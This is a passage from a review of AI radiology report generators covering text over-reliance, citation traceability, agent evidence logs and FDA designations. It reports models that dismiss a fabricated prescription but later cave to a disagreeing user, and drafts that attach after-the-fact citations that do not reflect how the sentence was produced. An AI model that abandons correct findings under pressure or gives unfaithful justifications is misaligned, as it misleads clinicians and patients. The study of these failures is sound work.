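| Added material | Answers that became wrong, reliable version | Answers that became wrong, misleading version | Share of the latter that followed the misleading suggestion |
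|---|---|---|---|
| Indication | 31.3% | 45.6% | 64.2% |
| Prior report | 28.1% | 60.9% | 64.7% |
| Preliminary note | 13.3% | 78.1% | 85.3% |
| Earlier X-ray | 29.2% | 35.7% | 18.0% |
| Arrow on the current X-ray | 42.4% | 61.7% | 16.5% |

The models did poorly with the image alone, which makes the switch rates hard to interpret. Their accuracy ranged from 8.3% to 35.8%, and random guessing among 12 options would give 8.3%. Some of the correct answers must have been lucky guesses, and almost any change to the input can alter a guess. This would explain why reliable material also turned more than a quarter of the correct answers into wrong ones, although some of the genuine indications and prior reports may not have fitted the current finding perfectly. The misleading indication did only moderately more damage than the genuine one, but the gap was far larger for the preliminary note.

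The direction of the errors is stronger evidence than their number that the models were taking their answers from the text. A model switching at random among the 11 other options would choose the misleading one about 9% of the time. With misleading text, 713 of 956 wrong switches (74.6%) were to that option, compared with 17.6% for misleading images. The gap between text and images was still 56 points among models that were at least 20% accurate from the image, so weak image reading can't account for the whole effect.

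Relying on the text helps when the text is right. GPT-5.5 answered 30.4% of all the cases correctly from the image alone, 70.8% with an accurate preliminary note and 10.8% with a misleading one. Whether such notes are useful in a hospital depends mainly on how often they are wrong, which the benchmark doesn't measure. The misleading texts may also be less plausible than real mistakes. A second radiologist reviewed 51 of the cases and judged the wrong finding plausible in only 31.

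The answer format could also exaggerate the effect. A model had to answer with a single letter, so it couldn't point out that the note and the image disagreed. In a report it could, and a radiologist who read this would know to look again.

### Did the text give away the answer?

*Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues, 2026) seems to show an even more extreme dependence on text. The researchers gave eight models a chest X-ray with a text about the patient and asked whether the X-ray was abnormal. Half of the 1,000 X-rays were normal, and the others showed one of five common conditions. The researchers then swapped either the text or the image for that of a patient for whom the correct answer was the opposite. They always scored the models against the original patient's label.

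| Input | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Qwen2-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching image and text | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Text from a patient with the opposite label | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Image from a patient with the opposite label | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Text only | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Image only | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.50 |

GPT-5's accuracy fell from 0.83 to 0.18 with contradictory text but hardly changed when the image was swapped. One would expect these scores from a program that ignored the image completely. If it inferred the correct label from the text 83% of the time, it would be wrong 83% of the time when given text from a patient with the opposite label, for an accuracy of 0.17.

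However, the text contained most of the answer. GPT-5 did as well with the text alone as with the text and image together. A doctor writes the short reason for an exam before anyone has seen the X-ray, so it would rarely show this reliably whether the X-ray is normal. Restrepo and colleagues describe the text in some places as the indication or history and in others as the report. Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues say they put the X-rays' radiology reports into the prompt in an earlier study that used the same swaps, *On the Risk of Misleading Reports* (2025). If the new study did the same, the models were repeating a radiologist's conclusions from the prompt.

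In that situation, following the text is reasonable. GPT-5 is right 67% of the time from the image and 83% of the time from the text. If the two kinds of error are independent and the text normally belongs to the patient, the text is right in about 71% of the cases where they disagree, so an ideal reader with the same accuracy from the image would also follow the text. The experiment does show that if a hospital's software attached the wrong patient's report, the image would offer almost no protection. It doesn't show that GPT-5 would follow an ordinary indication over a clearly visible finding.

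Restrepo and colleagues also added up to five made-up earlier reports to the prompt. Four covered the brain, abdomen, wrist and knee, and the fifth described an earlier chest X-ray that contradicted the current one. Accuracy barely changed for GPT-5, which went from 0.86 to 0.84, and Gemini 3 Pro, which went from 0.86 to 0.85. It fell more for smaller models, from 0.79 to 0.66 for LLaVA-1.5 and from 0.85 to 0.71 for the medical model MedGemma 1.5. The stronger models can evidently distinguish chest reports from reports on other body parts. But the prompt still contained the current patient's text, so they could have stayed accurate by using only that text, without relying more on the image.

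### Can a warning help?

The simplest remedy is to tell the model what to do when a document and an image disagree. Lee and colleagues tried this with GPT-5.5 on the 73 cases it had answered correctly from the image. The table shows how many of these answers became wrong.

| Instruction | Misleading prior report | Misleading preliminary note |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 54.8% | 76.7% |
| Treat the current image as the main evidence | 57.5% | 75.3% |
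| Prefer the image if the context disagrees with it | 37.0% | 41.1% |

A general reminder to rely on the image made no clear difference, and Restrepo and colleagues found the same with a similar instruction. The specific warning about conflict nearly halved the errors from the misleading note. This was a small pilot with one model, and Lee and colleagues didn't check whether the warning also made GPT-5.5 ignore accurate notes. If it did, the warning would improve safety but reduce the benefit of having the record.

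A model can also recognize that a document is unreliable and follow it anyway. *Seeing Through the Forgery Is Not Enough* (Ahmed, Biswas and colleagues, October 2026) tested four small open models on 400 yes-or-no questions about medical images. Whenever a model answered correctly, a scripted user disagreed for up to ten turns, with or without a picture of a fabricated prescription that stated the wrong answer. In 915 conversations, the model dismissed the prescription and kept its correct answer, for example by writing that the prescription didn't change what the scan showed. The model later gave in during 40% of these conversations.

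The effect of the document depended on the model. With one script, the prescription raised the share of abandoned answers from 45.9% to 89.6% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. With another, it lowered the share from 77.7% to 50.9% for the newer Qwen3-VL-8B, perhaps because the odd document made the model re-examine the image. Warning the models that all the documents were synthetic helped Qwen3-VL-8B under all three scripts when the user argued without a document. The same warning raised the share of answers that Qwen2.5-VL-7B abandoned after seeing the prescription, from 89.4% to 99.6% in one comparison. A hospital would therefore have to test any warning on the exact model it uses. A report generator doesn't normally argue with its user, so these percentages are weak evidence of how often a wrong document would spoil a report. They are still a reason to check the findings themselves rather than rely on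 a model's claim that it disregarded a document.

### Accurate documents can cause errors too

All the misleading texts so far were false for the patient. *CCD* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2025) tested genuine text by adding different sections of the patient's own report to the prompt. The prompt asked LLaVA-Med, a general biomedical model, to write findings from a single frontal X-ray. The last four columns are F1 scores for individual findings.

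| Section added | RadGraph F1 | Enlarged heart | Edema | Effusion | Atelectasis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.076 | 0.075 | 0.116 | 0.542 | 0.431 |
| Indication | 0.070 | 0.144 | 0.151 | 0.484 | 0.375 |
| History | 0.075 | 0.126 | 0.125 | 0.523 | 0.381 |
| Technique | 0.074 | 0.080 | 0.009 | 0.532 | 0.394 |
| Comparison | 0.059 | 0.063 | 0.027 | 0.418 | 0.313 |
| All four | 0.058 | 0.115 | 0.192 | 0.432 | 0.222 |

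The comparison section was the most harmful single section. It mentions earlier exams that LLaVA-Med never received, so the model could not use the section properly.

Adding the indication nearly doubled the score for an enlarged heart but lowered the scores for effusion and atelectasis. Zhang and colleagues suggest that an enlarged heart often accompanies other diseases that the indication mentions, whereas effusion and atelectasis require a close look at the image. If so, the model was inferring the enlarged heart from the record and relying less on the X-ray.

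The technique section names no disease, yet adding it cut the edema score to nearly zero. This is probably because LLaVA-Med hadn't learned to use such text, since the same section helped MedGemma in the tests by Kang and colleagues. LLaVA-Med also writes weak reports, with a RadGraph F1 below 0.08 in every test, so the table is better evidence about models not trained to use such text than about systems designed around the patient's record.

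### A classifier as a second opinion

Zhang and colleagues' remedy, clinical contrastive decoding, is applied as the model generates the report and needs no retraining. A separate classifier first estimates the probability of each of the 14 CheXpert labels from the image. The method then adjusts the generator's word choices in two stages.

The first stage is meant to reduce omissions. The program runs the generator with its usual prompt and again with a prompt that names every finding to which the classifier gave a probability above 50%. It blends the two results for each possible next word:

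blended score = (1 − α) × log p(word | usual prompt) + α × log p(word | prompt with findings)

When α is 0.5, the default, a word with probability 0.1 under the usual prompt and 0.4 under the other gets √(0.1 × 0.4) = 0.2. The program then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

The second stage is meant to suppress false findings. For a finding to which the classifier gives probability s, the program computes

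correction = log(s / (1 − s))

and limits it to between −log 10 and log 10, so that a very confident classifier can't take over completely. It then adds half of the correction to the scores of the words for that finding. If the classifier puts an effusion at 90%, the correction is log 9, and adding half of it makes the word "effusion" three times as likely relative to words without a correction. At 10%, the word becomes a third as likely.

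With the method, the chest X-ray report generator MAIRA-2 improved on MIMIC-CXR from 0.161 to 0.271 in F1 on five common findings and from 0.162 to 0.190 in RadGraph F1. F1 on the five findings rose by less than 0.01 for LLaVA-Rad and Libra, two generators that started with much higher scores and so had less room to improve. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the classifier's output with random numbers, MAIRA-2 scored about the same as without the method, so a useless classifier did little harm. A classifier that makes the same confident mistake on every similar patient might do more harm.

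The generators in these comparisons received no clinical sections in their prompts, although Zhang and colleagues introduce the method as an answer to the errors that such sections cause. The results show that a classifier can improve a report written from an image alone. Zhang and colleagues would have to repeat their prompt tests with the correction switched on to find out whether it also protects against a misleading indication or comparison.

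## Whether a reader can trace a statement to its source

When a false finding in a draft comes from another patient's report or an outdated note, a radiologist can in principle find the document, see the mistake and remove it. This is one of the main arguments for document-grounded systems, but it combines three separate questions. Suppose a draft says a patient has a small left pleural effusion, and a stored report with the same words appears beside it on the screen.

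1. Can a person read the source? In this case, yes.
2. Did the source cause the statement? Perhaps not, because the program might have written the same sentence without it.
3. Does seeing the source help a radiologist catch errors? It could, but it could also make a false sentence more convincing.

Whether a reader can read a source is a separate question from whether the source affected the draft, and the answers can differ for the same system. A row in a memory matrix might cause a sentence even though nobody can read the row, while a readable report might have had no effect on the draft.

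### Pictures of attention and memory

Nobody can read a learned module directly, so researchers usually explain it with pictures, most commonly attention maps. An attention map can reveal an obvious fault, such as high weights on a corner of the image for a sentence about the heart. But "there is a left effusion" and "there is no left effusion" both require looking at the base of the left lung, so a true statement and a false one can have the same map.

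The weights also don't measure influence. Attention blends memory rows, which are lists of numbers, and each row's effect depends on its contents as well as its weight. Suppose two rows get weights of 0.9 and 0.1. With a weight of 1, the first would raise the score of the word "effusion" by 0.1 and the second by 5. Their actual contributions are 0.09 and 0.5, so the second row supplies about 85% of the effect with a tenth of the weight.

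Researchers in language processing argued in 2019 about whether attention weights explain a network's output. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace found that the weights often agreed poorly with other measures of which words had mattered to a network, and that very different weights could often produce almost the same output. Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that a second possible explanation doesn't make the first one worthless, and that the alternative weights did poorly in a test of how much useful information they carried. Neither paper justifies treating an attention map as proof of what mattered to a network. Attention may be informative about a particular network, but someone has to test whether it is.

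Plots of memory vectors have a similar limit. The R2GenCMN plot for "lung" shows that the word and the image region used similar vectors, but not what the decoder would have written without them. Those vectors may also serve many other words. A cluster plot places similar vectors close together, so it shows only which vectors are similar. Labelling the rows wouldn't work for R2Gen either, because its memory rows don't match the patterns in reports one to one, according to Chen and colleagues.

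METransformer's expert tokens have the same problem, because they don't seem to keep the same specialty from one patient to the next.

### What deleting a row would show

Researchers could get stronger evidence than a picture gives by deleting a memory row, generating the report again and seeing which sentences change. The test still needs care, as the earlier toy version of R2GenCMN's lookup shows. There, the program kept the two best of four vectors, A and B, with weights of 0.73 and 0.27.

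| Change to the memory | Result of the lookup |
|---|---|
| None | (1.46, 1.00, 0.54, 0.27) |
| Delete A, so that C takes the free place | (0, 1.27, 1.46, 1.00) |
| Keep A's weight but set its values to 0 | (0, 0.27, 0.54, 0.27) |

Deleting A also brings in C and raises B's weight to 0.73, so a change in the sentence could come from losing A or from adding C. A may have contributed even if the sentence stays the same, because another vector may hold much the same information. Setting A's values to zero avoids the replacement but gives the decoder a weaker signal than any it received in training. Researchers would therefore have to try both methods on many patients and compare the results with those from deleting rows at random.

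The papers on R2Gen, R2GenCMN and M2KT report no such test. Their ablations remove or resize the whole memory, which shows that the memory affects reports in general but doesn't connect any row to any sentence. The closest test on a report generator is Li and colleagues' correction for comparison language, which gives causal evidence because they changed the decoder's internal numbers and then measured the effect on the text.

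But it answers only the second of the three questions. Even if researchers proved that one row had caused the word "effusion", a radiologist would have only a list of numbers and could not judge from it whether the word was right for this patient. To find a readable source, researchers would also have to work out which training reports had shaped the row, and in R2GenCMN many thousands of reports shaped every row a little. EKAGen is an exception because each of its sets of vectors comes from one real report.

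### Citations and refusals

A retrieval system starts with readable sources, so its designers can require the draft to cite them. *Grounded Multimodal Retrieval-Augmented Drafting of Radiology Impressions Using Case-Based Similarity Search* (Samanta, 2026) describes a small system of this kind, built from 2,696 pairs of images and impressions from MIMIC-CXR. It retrieves the most similar cases and drafts an impression with either a small language model or a fixed summarizing procedure. The draft must cite the cases that support it. If the best match is too weak, the system produces no draft.

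The system's citation coverage was 0.867 on average. Coverage is the share of expected case markers that appear in the draft, so a draft that cites two of three expected cases scores 0.67. The measure doesn't check whether a cited case supports the sentence next to it. A draft containing an invented pneumothorax would score 1 if it cited all three cases, even if none of them mentioned a pneumothorax. Samanta acknowledges that coverage is an imperfect stand-in for factual correctness.

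The paper's example shows that cited cases can fail to support every word of a statement. The draft reports "mild bibasilar atelectasis" (slight collapse at the base of both lungs) and cites the first and second cases. The first case mentions atelectasis there but doesn't call it mild. The third case calls it mild, but the draft doesn't cite that case for this sentence. The difference is harmless in this example, but in another patient the unsupported word could be "left" or "large", and an error could cause harm.

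The system correctly refused a photograph that wasn't a chest X-ray. But it never refused on the evaluation set, where the best matches had an average similarity of 0.980. The search results suggest that it should sometimes have refused, because when it searched by image alone, only 63.3% of queries had a case with the right disease among the top five. The two tests may have used different patients, but a threshold that every X-ray passes can't separate good matches from bad ones. Idoko and colleagues had much the same problem, as even the most similar reports they retrieved led to false findings.

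The paper's better search result, a success rate of 97.5%, comes from blending each image's numbers with those of its impression. A new patient has no impression yet, because the system is supposed to write it, so the deployed version searches by image alone. Some exams supplied several images with the same impression. Samanta doesn't describe keeping these apart, so some of the successful matches may have been other images from the same exam.

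### Citations added after the fact

Whether a sentence came from the case it cites depends on how the program writes. CXR-RePaiR copies stored reports and STAR3 copies stored sentences, so the source of each sentence is certain. Samanta's fixed procedure can only summarize the retrieved text, so its sources are nearly as certain. A language model produces a case marker in the same way as any other word, so it may write a sentence from the image or from patterns learned in training and then add the marker of a case that happens to agree.

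A program could also write the whole draft first and then search for reports that support it. With a large collection, it would nearly always find some. Sun and colleagues found that for almost every patient, some stored report had the right combination of five common findings, so a search for the wrong combination would probably succeed too. If the draft mentions an effusion that the patient doesn't have, the program can attach a real report about another patient who had one. The citation would be accurate and readable, but it would provide no evidence about the current patient.

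A model's written explanations raise the same doubt. Salmè, Siciliano and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Enhanced Multimodal RAG*, note that such explanations often justify an answer plausibly without faithfully describing how the model reached it. They add that retrieval shows what information was available to the model but not how the model used it.

With documents, at least, a hospital can trace a sentence simply by removing the cited report, generating the draft again and checking whether the sentence disappears. Idoko and colleagues did something similar on a larger scale by switching from matching to mismatched reports, and the false findings changed with the documents. Designers can also make sources easier to trace by limiting what the model that writes the report receives. In RA-RRG, GPT-4o never gets the image, so any correct statement it makes about the patient must be either drawn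 from the retrieved phrases or a lucky guess.

### CEMRAG: naming what the image contains

Salmè and colleagues try to give retrieval a readable link to the image. Their method, CEMRAG, first turns the X-ray into a list of numbers v and then describes v as a mixture of named concepts. The vocabulary consists of the 200 most frequent two-word phrases in the training reports, such as "endotracheal tube" (a breathing tube). Each phrase has its own list of numbers, which forms one column of a matrix C. The program looks for amounts α, none of them negative, that make the following sum as small as possible:

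‖Cα − v‖² + 2λ × (α₁ + α₂ + … + α₂₀₀)

The first term is small when the mixture is close to the image. The second adds a penalty for every concept in the mixture, so most amounts end up at zero. The program takes the five concepts with the largest amounts and gives them to a language model as keywords, along with the reports of the three most similar images. The instructions tell the model to give more weight to sentences that contain a keyword. The concepts therefore influence how the model uses the retrieved reports but not which reports the program retrieves.

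The table gives micro-averaged clinical F1 for the LLaVA-Med version of the system.

| Text added to the image | MIMIC-CXR, no fine-tuning | MIMIC-CXR, fine-tuned | IU X-Ray, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.255 | 0.470 | 0.326 |
| Concepts | 0.401 | 0.476 | 0.336 |
| Retrieved reports | 0.498 | 0.477 | 0.468 |
| Both (CEMRAG) | 0.502 | 0.488 | 0.501 |

Adding concepts to the retrieved reports brings small gains on MIMIC-CXR and a larger one on IU X-Ray, where the retrieved reports come from a different hospital. These results support Salmè and colleagues' conclusion that a system can become more transparent without losing accuracy, but not the stronger claim that concepts always improve retrieval-based reports. After fine-tuning on MIMIC-CXR, concepts alone gave a RadGraph F1 of 0.188, compared with 0.177 for the full method.

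One patient had a catheter in the right internal jugular vein in the neck. Given only retrieved reports, the model also described a catheter on the left that wasn't there, an error Salmè and colleagues attribute to details from similar patients entering the report. The error disappeared when the model was given the keywords as well. But the keyword was only "internal jugular", with no side, so it would have matched a sentence about either catheter.

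Some errors also remained in the new report. It placed the tip of the right catheter in the lower part of the large vein above the heart, while the radiologist had placed it in the middle. It also described the breathing tube as "slightly advanced", which is a comparison with an earlier exam. Both statements appear in the report that the model wrote without keywords, so they probably came from the retrieved documents. A reader who saw the correct keyword "endotracheal tube" might assume that the image supported the whole sentence about the tube.

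Some of the concepts aren't visual. For another patient, the program selected "appropriate clinical", a fragment of "in the appropriate clinical setting". A vocabulary of frequent phrases is also likely to leave out rare findings, which the program then can't select.

CEMRAG comes with heat maps for individual concepts. In the published examples, the map for "endotracheal tube" follows the tube, and the map for "median sternotomy" (a past operation through the breastbone) highlights the wires left by surgeons. These maps are more specific than ordinary attention maps because they show which image regions bring the X-ray's numerical representation closer to that of a named phrase. However, the maps describe the encoder that supplies LLaVA-Med with the image, while a different encoder chose the keywords. Salmè and colleagues point out that the maps also don't show how the language model combines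 concepts into sentences, which is the step where "slightly advanced" entered the report.

### EviAgent: a log of the evidence

Qi, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *EviAgent*, record the steps before the report as well. Their system is an agent, which means that a language model chooses and runs other programs. The model, Qwen3-VL-8B, first makes a plan and then calls tools for up to ten rounds:

- A classifier lists the diseases it detects in the X-ray.
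- Other tools identify the direction of the X-ray beam, draw boxes around findings and outline parts of the body.
- A search retrieves four reports from a collection with 50 cases for each of the 14 CheXpert labels.
- A web search can look up medical facts.

The language model then condenses the results into an evidence log and writes the report from it. A reader can see, for example, that the classifier detected edema and where another tool located it.

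Qi and colleagues removed one kind of tool at a time, which shows how much each kind affected the reports. The first column below measures how similar the generated report's 14 disease labels are to those of the radiologist's report. The other two use a score that combines wording with RadGraph's facts. Higher is better in every column.

| Version | Disease labels, MIMIC-CXR | Combined score, MIMIC-CXR | Combined score, IU X-Ray |
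|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 43.6 | 76.6 | 110.2 |
| No classifier | 23.1 | 65.1 | 83.9 |
| No tools for locating findings | 43.0 | 75.3 | 104.6 |
| No retrieved reports | 43.4 | 76.2 | 91.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B alone | 26.1 | 64.2 | 74.7 |

On MIMIC-CXR, nearly all of the improvement in disease labels depends on the classifier, a network that nobody can read. Removing the retrieved reports, which are the easiest part of the log for a doctor to read, hardly changes the labels. Retrieval mattered more on IU X-Ray, but mainly for the combined score. Removing the reports there lowered the label score only from 52.2 to 50.4, so they may have helped more with wording than with diagnosis.

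Qi and colleagues use one of EviAgent's mistakes to show the value of the log. The radiologist described streaky opacities at the base of both lungs and mild congestion, but EviAgent reported an opacity on the left and edema. The log shows that the classifier had detected edema and that the opacity had a single box, labelled "left". Qi and colleagues conclude that the language model had faithfully passed on the tools' errors.

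The coordinates in the log give some reason to doubt this. If they follow the usual order, the box for the opacity runs from 5% to 38% of the way across the image. That is the left side of the picture, which shows the patient's right lung on a standard frontal X-ray. The box for the heart extends mostly towards the other side, as it should in a standard view. The locating tool may therefore have found one of the two real opacities, and a program may have introduced the word "left" when it turned the coordinates into words. A reader could discover this only because the log includes the coordinates.

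The same report mentions a central line and an endotracheal tube. The classifier's entry is only "support device", and the radiologist described a tracheostomy tube, which enters through the neck. In the paper's other example, the report describes a widened mediastinum (the space between the lungs), which is in neither the printed log nor the radiologist's report. These details could have come from the retrieved reports, the image or the language model's weights. The log makes many statements traceable, but Qi and colleagues overstate this when they call the system fully traceable. They do warn that traceability doesn't guarantee accuracy and that a radiologist must check every report.

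### Correcting a source

Tracing an error is most useful if someone can then fix it. An error in a stored document is quick to fix, because a deletion or correction takes effect at the next search. If the hospital also records which documents went into each draft, it can find every earlier report whose draft used the faulty document and check it again.

Deletion can still be incomplete. The same mistake may occur in many stored reports, as "unchanged" did in the sentences that Park and colleagues retrieved, so the hospital has to search for all of them. The generator may also have learned from the document. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA on the kind of reports it later retrieved, and deleting a report from the collection wouldn't remove what the model had already learned from it.

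When a generator has learned a bad association, the hospital first has to find out what is wrong. If the generator tends to report an effusion whenever the heart is large, no single row or report contains the error. There are broadly three ways to correct it, and each can have side effects.

Retraining on corrected reports is the most thorough approach, but the corrections can also remove real findings, as happened when researchers deleted every sentence that contained a comparison.

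Another option is to adjust the network's internal values while it generates text, as Li and colleagues did. This is faster and reversible, but in their tests it reduced the unwanted language without eliminating it.

Engineers could also edit the module, for example by deleting a memory vector. Each lookup in R2GenCMN uses 32 of the 2,048 vectors. If it used all vectors equally often, each would take part in one lookup out of 64. A 60-word report requires 480 lookups for the words alone, so each vector would contribute about seven times per report. Deleting one to fix a sentence about effusions could therefore change sentences about the heart or the ribs, and engineers would have to retest the system on many patients to find out.

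EviAgent falls between these cases. Engineers can use its log to trace an error to the classifier. They would still have to retrain or replace the classifier, but they could leave the rest of the system alone.

### Does seeing the source help radiologists?

How much a cited report helps a radiologist catch an error depends partly on where the error came from. If the generator wrongly reports an effusion because of patterns it learned in training, and the cited report doesn't mention one, comparing the sentence with the report exposes the mistake. If the generator copied the effusion from the cited report, this comparison will miss the error because the two match. The radiologist can then find it only by checking the X-ray, which the matching report may make seem unnecessary.

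The patient's own record is easier to check than a report on another patient in one respect, since a doctor can ask whether an earlier effusion is still there. With another patient's report, the doctor can usefully ask only whether this patient's image shows the same finding, and has to answer that from the image anyway.

These systems' evaluations don't show whether radiologists benefit. Samanta acknowledges that no radiologist formally reviewed the drafts. Salmè and colleagues relied on automatic scores and selected examples, and Qi and colleagues had another language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, grade the reports. A suitable experiment would give radiologists the same drafts, some with planted errors, and show them either no source, a relevant source or a misleading one. It would measure how many errors they caught, how many correct findings they deleted and how long they took.

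Studies of AI tools in use are larger but address a different question. AuntMinnie's *Clinical utility study confirms need for strong AI oversight* reports on 32,501 CT scans of patients with suspected blood clots in the lungs. Radiologists had the output of a tool from Aidoc, including a heat map of suspected clots, and agreed with the tool 98% of the time. Most such scans show no clot, so a radiologist and a tool that both usually report none will often agree. The radiologists also knew the tool's answer, so high agreement could mean that the tool was accurate or that they deferred to it. The study didn't compare them with radiologists who got the answer without the map, so the agreement rate can't show whether the map helped.

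### The First Read evaluation

Aidoc is also developing First Read, which drafts reports from chest X-rays and CT scans. In November 2026, the company released preliminary results from more than 20,000 exams (Imaging Technology News, *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI*, 2026). Other radiologists rated the finished reports without knowing which ones a colleague had written with First Read. The announcement calls this a peer-review study, meaning that radiologists reviewed one another's reports, not that a journal reviewed the research.

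| | Without First Read | With First Read |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray: reviewer agreed with the report | 93.9% | 96.2% |
| Chest X-ray: discrepancy likely to matter clinically | 4.8% | 3.3% |
| CT: reviewer agreed with the report | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| CT: discrepancy likely to matter clinically | 4.4% | 2.4% |

The company describes these differences as reductions of 31% for chest X-rays and 45% for CT. In absolute terms, there were 15 fewer important discrepancies per 1,000 chest X-rays and 20 fewer per 1,000 CT scans. This is a worthwhile improvement if First Read caused it, but we can't tell that from the rates alone, because they would also differ if the exams with First Read had been easier or had gone to more experienced radiologists.

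The results are better evidence about drafting than the automatic scores of research systems, because radiologists finished the reports and other radiologists judged them. But they don't show how well the radiologists checked the drafts. Suppose one program makes 100 important errors per 1,000 drafts and radiologists correct 67 of them, while another makes 40 and they correct 7. Both leave 33 errors, the rate for chest X-rays with First Read, although in the second case the radiologists leave most of the errors uncorrected. The comparison also tests First Read as a whole, so it can't separate the effect of the draft from the effect of any evidence shown with it.

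### What a breakthrough designation means

First Read also has a breakthrough designation from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which Aidoc (2026) announced in June. The FDA grants this designation well before it decides whether a product works. According to the agency's *Breakthrough Devices Program* page, a company can apply at any time before it asks for permission to market the device, and can expect a decision within 60 days. The device must offer more effective treatment or diagnosis of a life-threatening or irreversibly debilitating condition and meet at least one further criterion. The designation gives the company more contact with the agency's experts and priority in later reviews, but the device must still meet the usual standards of safety and effectiveness before the company can sell it.

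The designation may also cover less than the planned product, because the FDA grants the status to a device for a particular use. *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays* (Reuter, 2026) describes a feature that would write preliminary reports for more than 100 findings. MedTech Spectrum's *Aidoc receives FDA breakthrough status for AI radiology report drafting* states that the designation concerns four life-threatening findings and that First Read is neither cleared nor approved.

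By the end of June 2026, the FDA had granted 1,320 breakthrough designations, and 210 of the devices had received marketing authorization for the designated use. Many of the others are still in development, so the difference isn't a failure rate, but it shows that a designation is far from approval. The FDA generally can't disclose a designation before it authorizes the device, so news of one normally comes from the company.

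Mosaic Clinical Technologies has announced an FDA breakthrough device designation for a similar product, Cognita CXR. AuntMinnie's *Cognita CXR AI secures U.S. FDA breakthrough device designation* reports that, in the company's internal results, radiologists using the software improved their detection of "certain findings" by 16% to 65% and worked 18% more efficiently. These figures don't show how detection of other findings changed, or how often the drafts led radiologists to report something that wasn't there.

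Some questions about a device can remain open even after full authorization. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, describes a study of 75 authorized breakthrough devices, 9 of which were recalled. The FDA had required follow-up studies for 30 devices, and 19 of those studies were delayed. The breakthrough program also covers implants and laboratory tests, so these numbers don't predict how report-writing software will perform.

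## Systems that combine both, and what direct comparisons show

Many recent report generators use both kinds of knowledge. They search a collection of real reports and use a trained network to select the ones that fit the patient and to set how much to rely on them. The published scores of different systems rarely measure the same thing, so it is hard to tell from them whether the documents or the learned parts contribute more.

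### Why published scores can't settle the dispute

The way researchers average clinical F1 can matter more than the design of the system. *PromptMRG* (2023) describes a generator that predicts diagnoses first and uses them to guide the decoder. On MIMIC-CXR, its F1 is 0.476 when averaged over exams and 0.381 when averaged over diseases, for the same reports. *RADAR* (Hou, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports a disease-averaged F1 of 0.460 for its own system. RADAR therefore looks slightly worse than PromptMRG if a table lists PromptMRG's exam-averaged score, and much better if it lists the disease-averaged one. Counting uncertain findings as positive raises RADAR's score to 0.497.

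Test sets also differ. The usual IU X-Ray test set has 590 samples, with only two positive cases each of consolidation, pneumonia and pneumothorax. PromptMRG's developers considered this too few, so they tested a model trained only on MIMIC-CXR on 4,168 samples instead. On this harder test, R2Gen's BLEU score was 0.059, compared with 0.165 in its original paper. Yet *MAC-RRG* lists PromptMRG's 0.098 from the harder test in the same column as its own 0.197, which comes from a model trained on IU X-Ray. It also swaps two of PromptMRG's other text scores in the same row.

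Rerunning a baseline can change the size of a lead, even on the same test set. RG-MVR, a later system, has a reported F1 of 0.483, which is 0.007 above PromptMRG's published score. When RG-MVR's developers ran PromptMRG themselves, it scored 0.455, which widened the lead to 0.028.

The systems also have different image encoders and language models. R2Gen has a small decoder and receives only the current images. RADAR has a language model with 3.8 billion parameters and also receives the indication and the previous X-ray, if there is one. The gap between their scores is therefore very weak evidence about memory networks or retrieval. Better evidence comes from switching off one source of knowledge at a time in a single system.

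### Switching off one source

PromptMRG retrieves the encoded reports of 21 similar cases and passes them to a classifier, not to its decoder. The classifier labels each disease as positive, negative, uncertain or not mentioned, and the decoder receives one special token for each label. Adding these tokens raised F1 from 0.370 to 0.444, and adding labels for four more abnormalities raised it to 0.451. Adding the retrieved reports raised it by another 0.013.

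The developers also tested other ways of giving the decoder the diagnosis. Plain text such as "Pneumonia: Positive;" worked almost as well as the special tokens, with an F1 of 0.446. When the decoder instead received the internal numbers from which the classifier derived its labels, F1 fell to 0.357, lower than with no diagnosis. In this network, at least, an explicit label was far more useful than the same information in unlabelled numbers.

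*MAC-RRG*, which looks up knowledge after writing a draft, was tested with a medical graph and with retrieved text. On CheXpert Plus, its clinical F1 was 0.260 with neither source, 0.286 with the graph, 0.288 with the text and 0.292 with both. Either source alone gave most of the gain from using both, so the two seem to overlap. A module that fuses them raised the score to 0.295. The differences among the versions that use at least one source are smaller than the variation between saved versions of the complete system, whose F1 ranged from 0.289 to 0.305. The version with neither source has the same scores as those listed for R2GenGPT, so the gain from adding a first source may partly come from other changes to the network.

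### RG-MVR: a weight for each source

*Retrieval-Grounded Multi-View Reasoning for Clinically Reliable Radiology Report Generation* describes RG-MVR, which builds on PromptMRG and seems to offer a direct contest between memory and retrieval. For each patient, it works as follows:

1. It retrieves a set of training reports. Each is a list of 512 numbers, with no text attached.
2. A small network condenses the whole set into one list, m, the "dense memory summary".
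3. Separately, the program picks the few reports most similar to the image and blends them into another list, r.
4. A gate, g, mixes this evidence with the image features, v. The gate's values lie between 0 and 1 and depend on both inputs: e = g ⊙ r + (1 − g) ⊙ v
5. The program computes three weights that add up to 1 and blends all the sources: f = α₁v + α₂m + α₃e
6. A classifier uses the result, along with v and e, to predict whether the report should mention each disease and, if so, whether as positive, negative or uncertain. The decoder receives these predictions as tokens.

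The gate is meant to weaken evidence that the image doesn't support. Suppose one feature has a value of 0.1 in the image, 0.4 in the memory summary and 0.8 in the retrieved evidence. A gate of 0.25 reduces the evidence to 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.275. With weights of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, the blend is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.275, or about 0.18.

In this example, the evidence term has a weight of 0.3, but three-quarters of that term comes from the image, so the retrieved reports get a weight of only 0.075. A hospital would therefore mislead its radiologists if it displayed the three weights to show how much a draft relied on old reports. The developers acknowledge that they don't know whether the weights reflect the accuracy of the evidence.

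The memory summary and the retrieved evidence also condense the same encoded reports in different ways. Neither gives the decoder text that a person could read.

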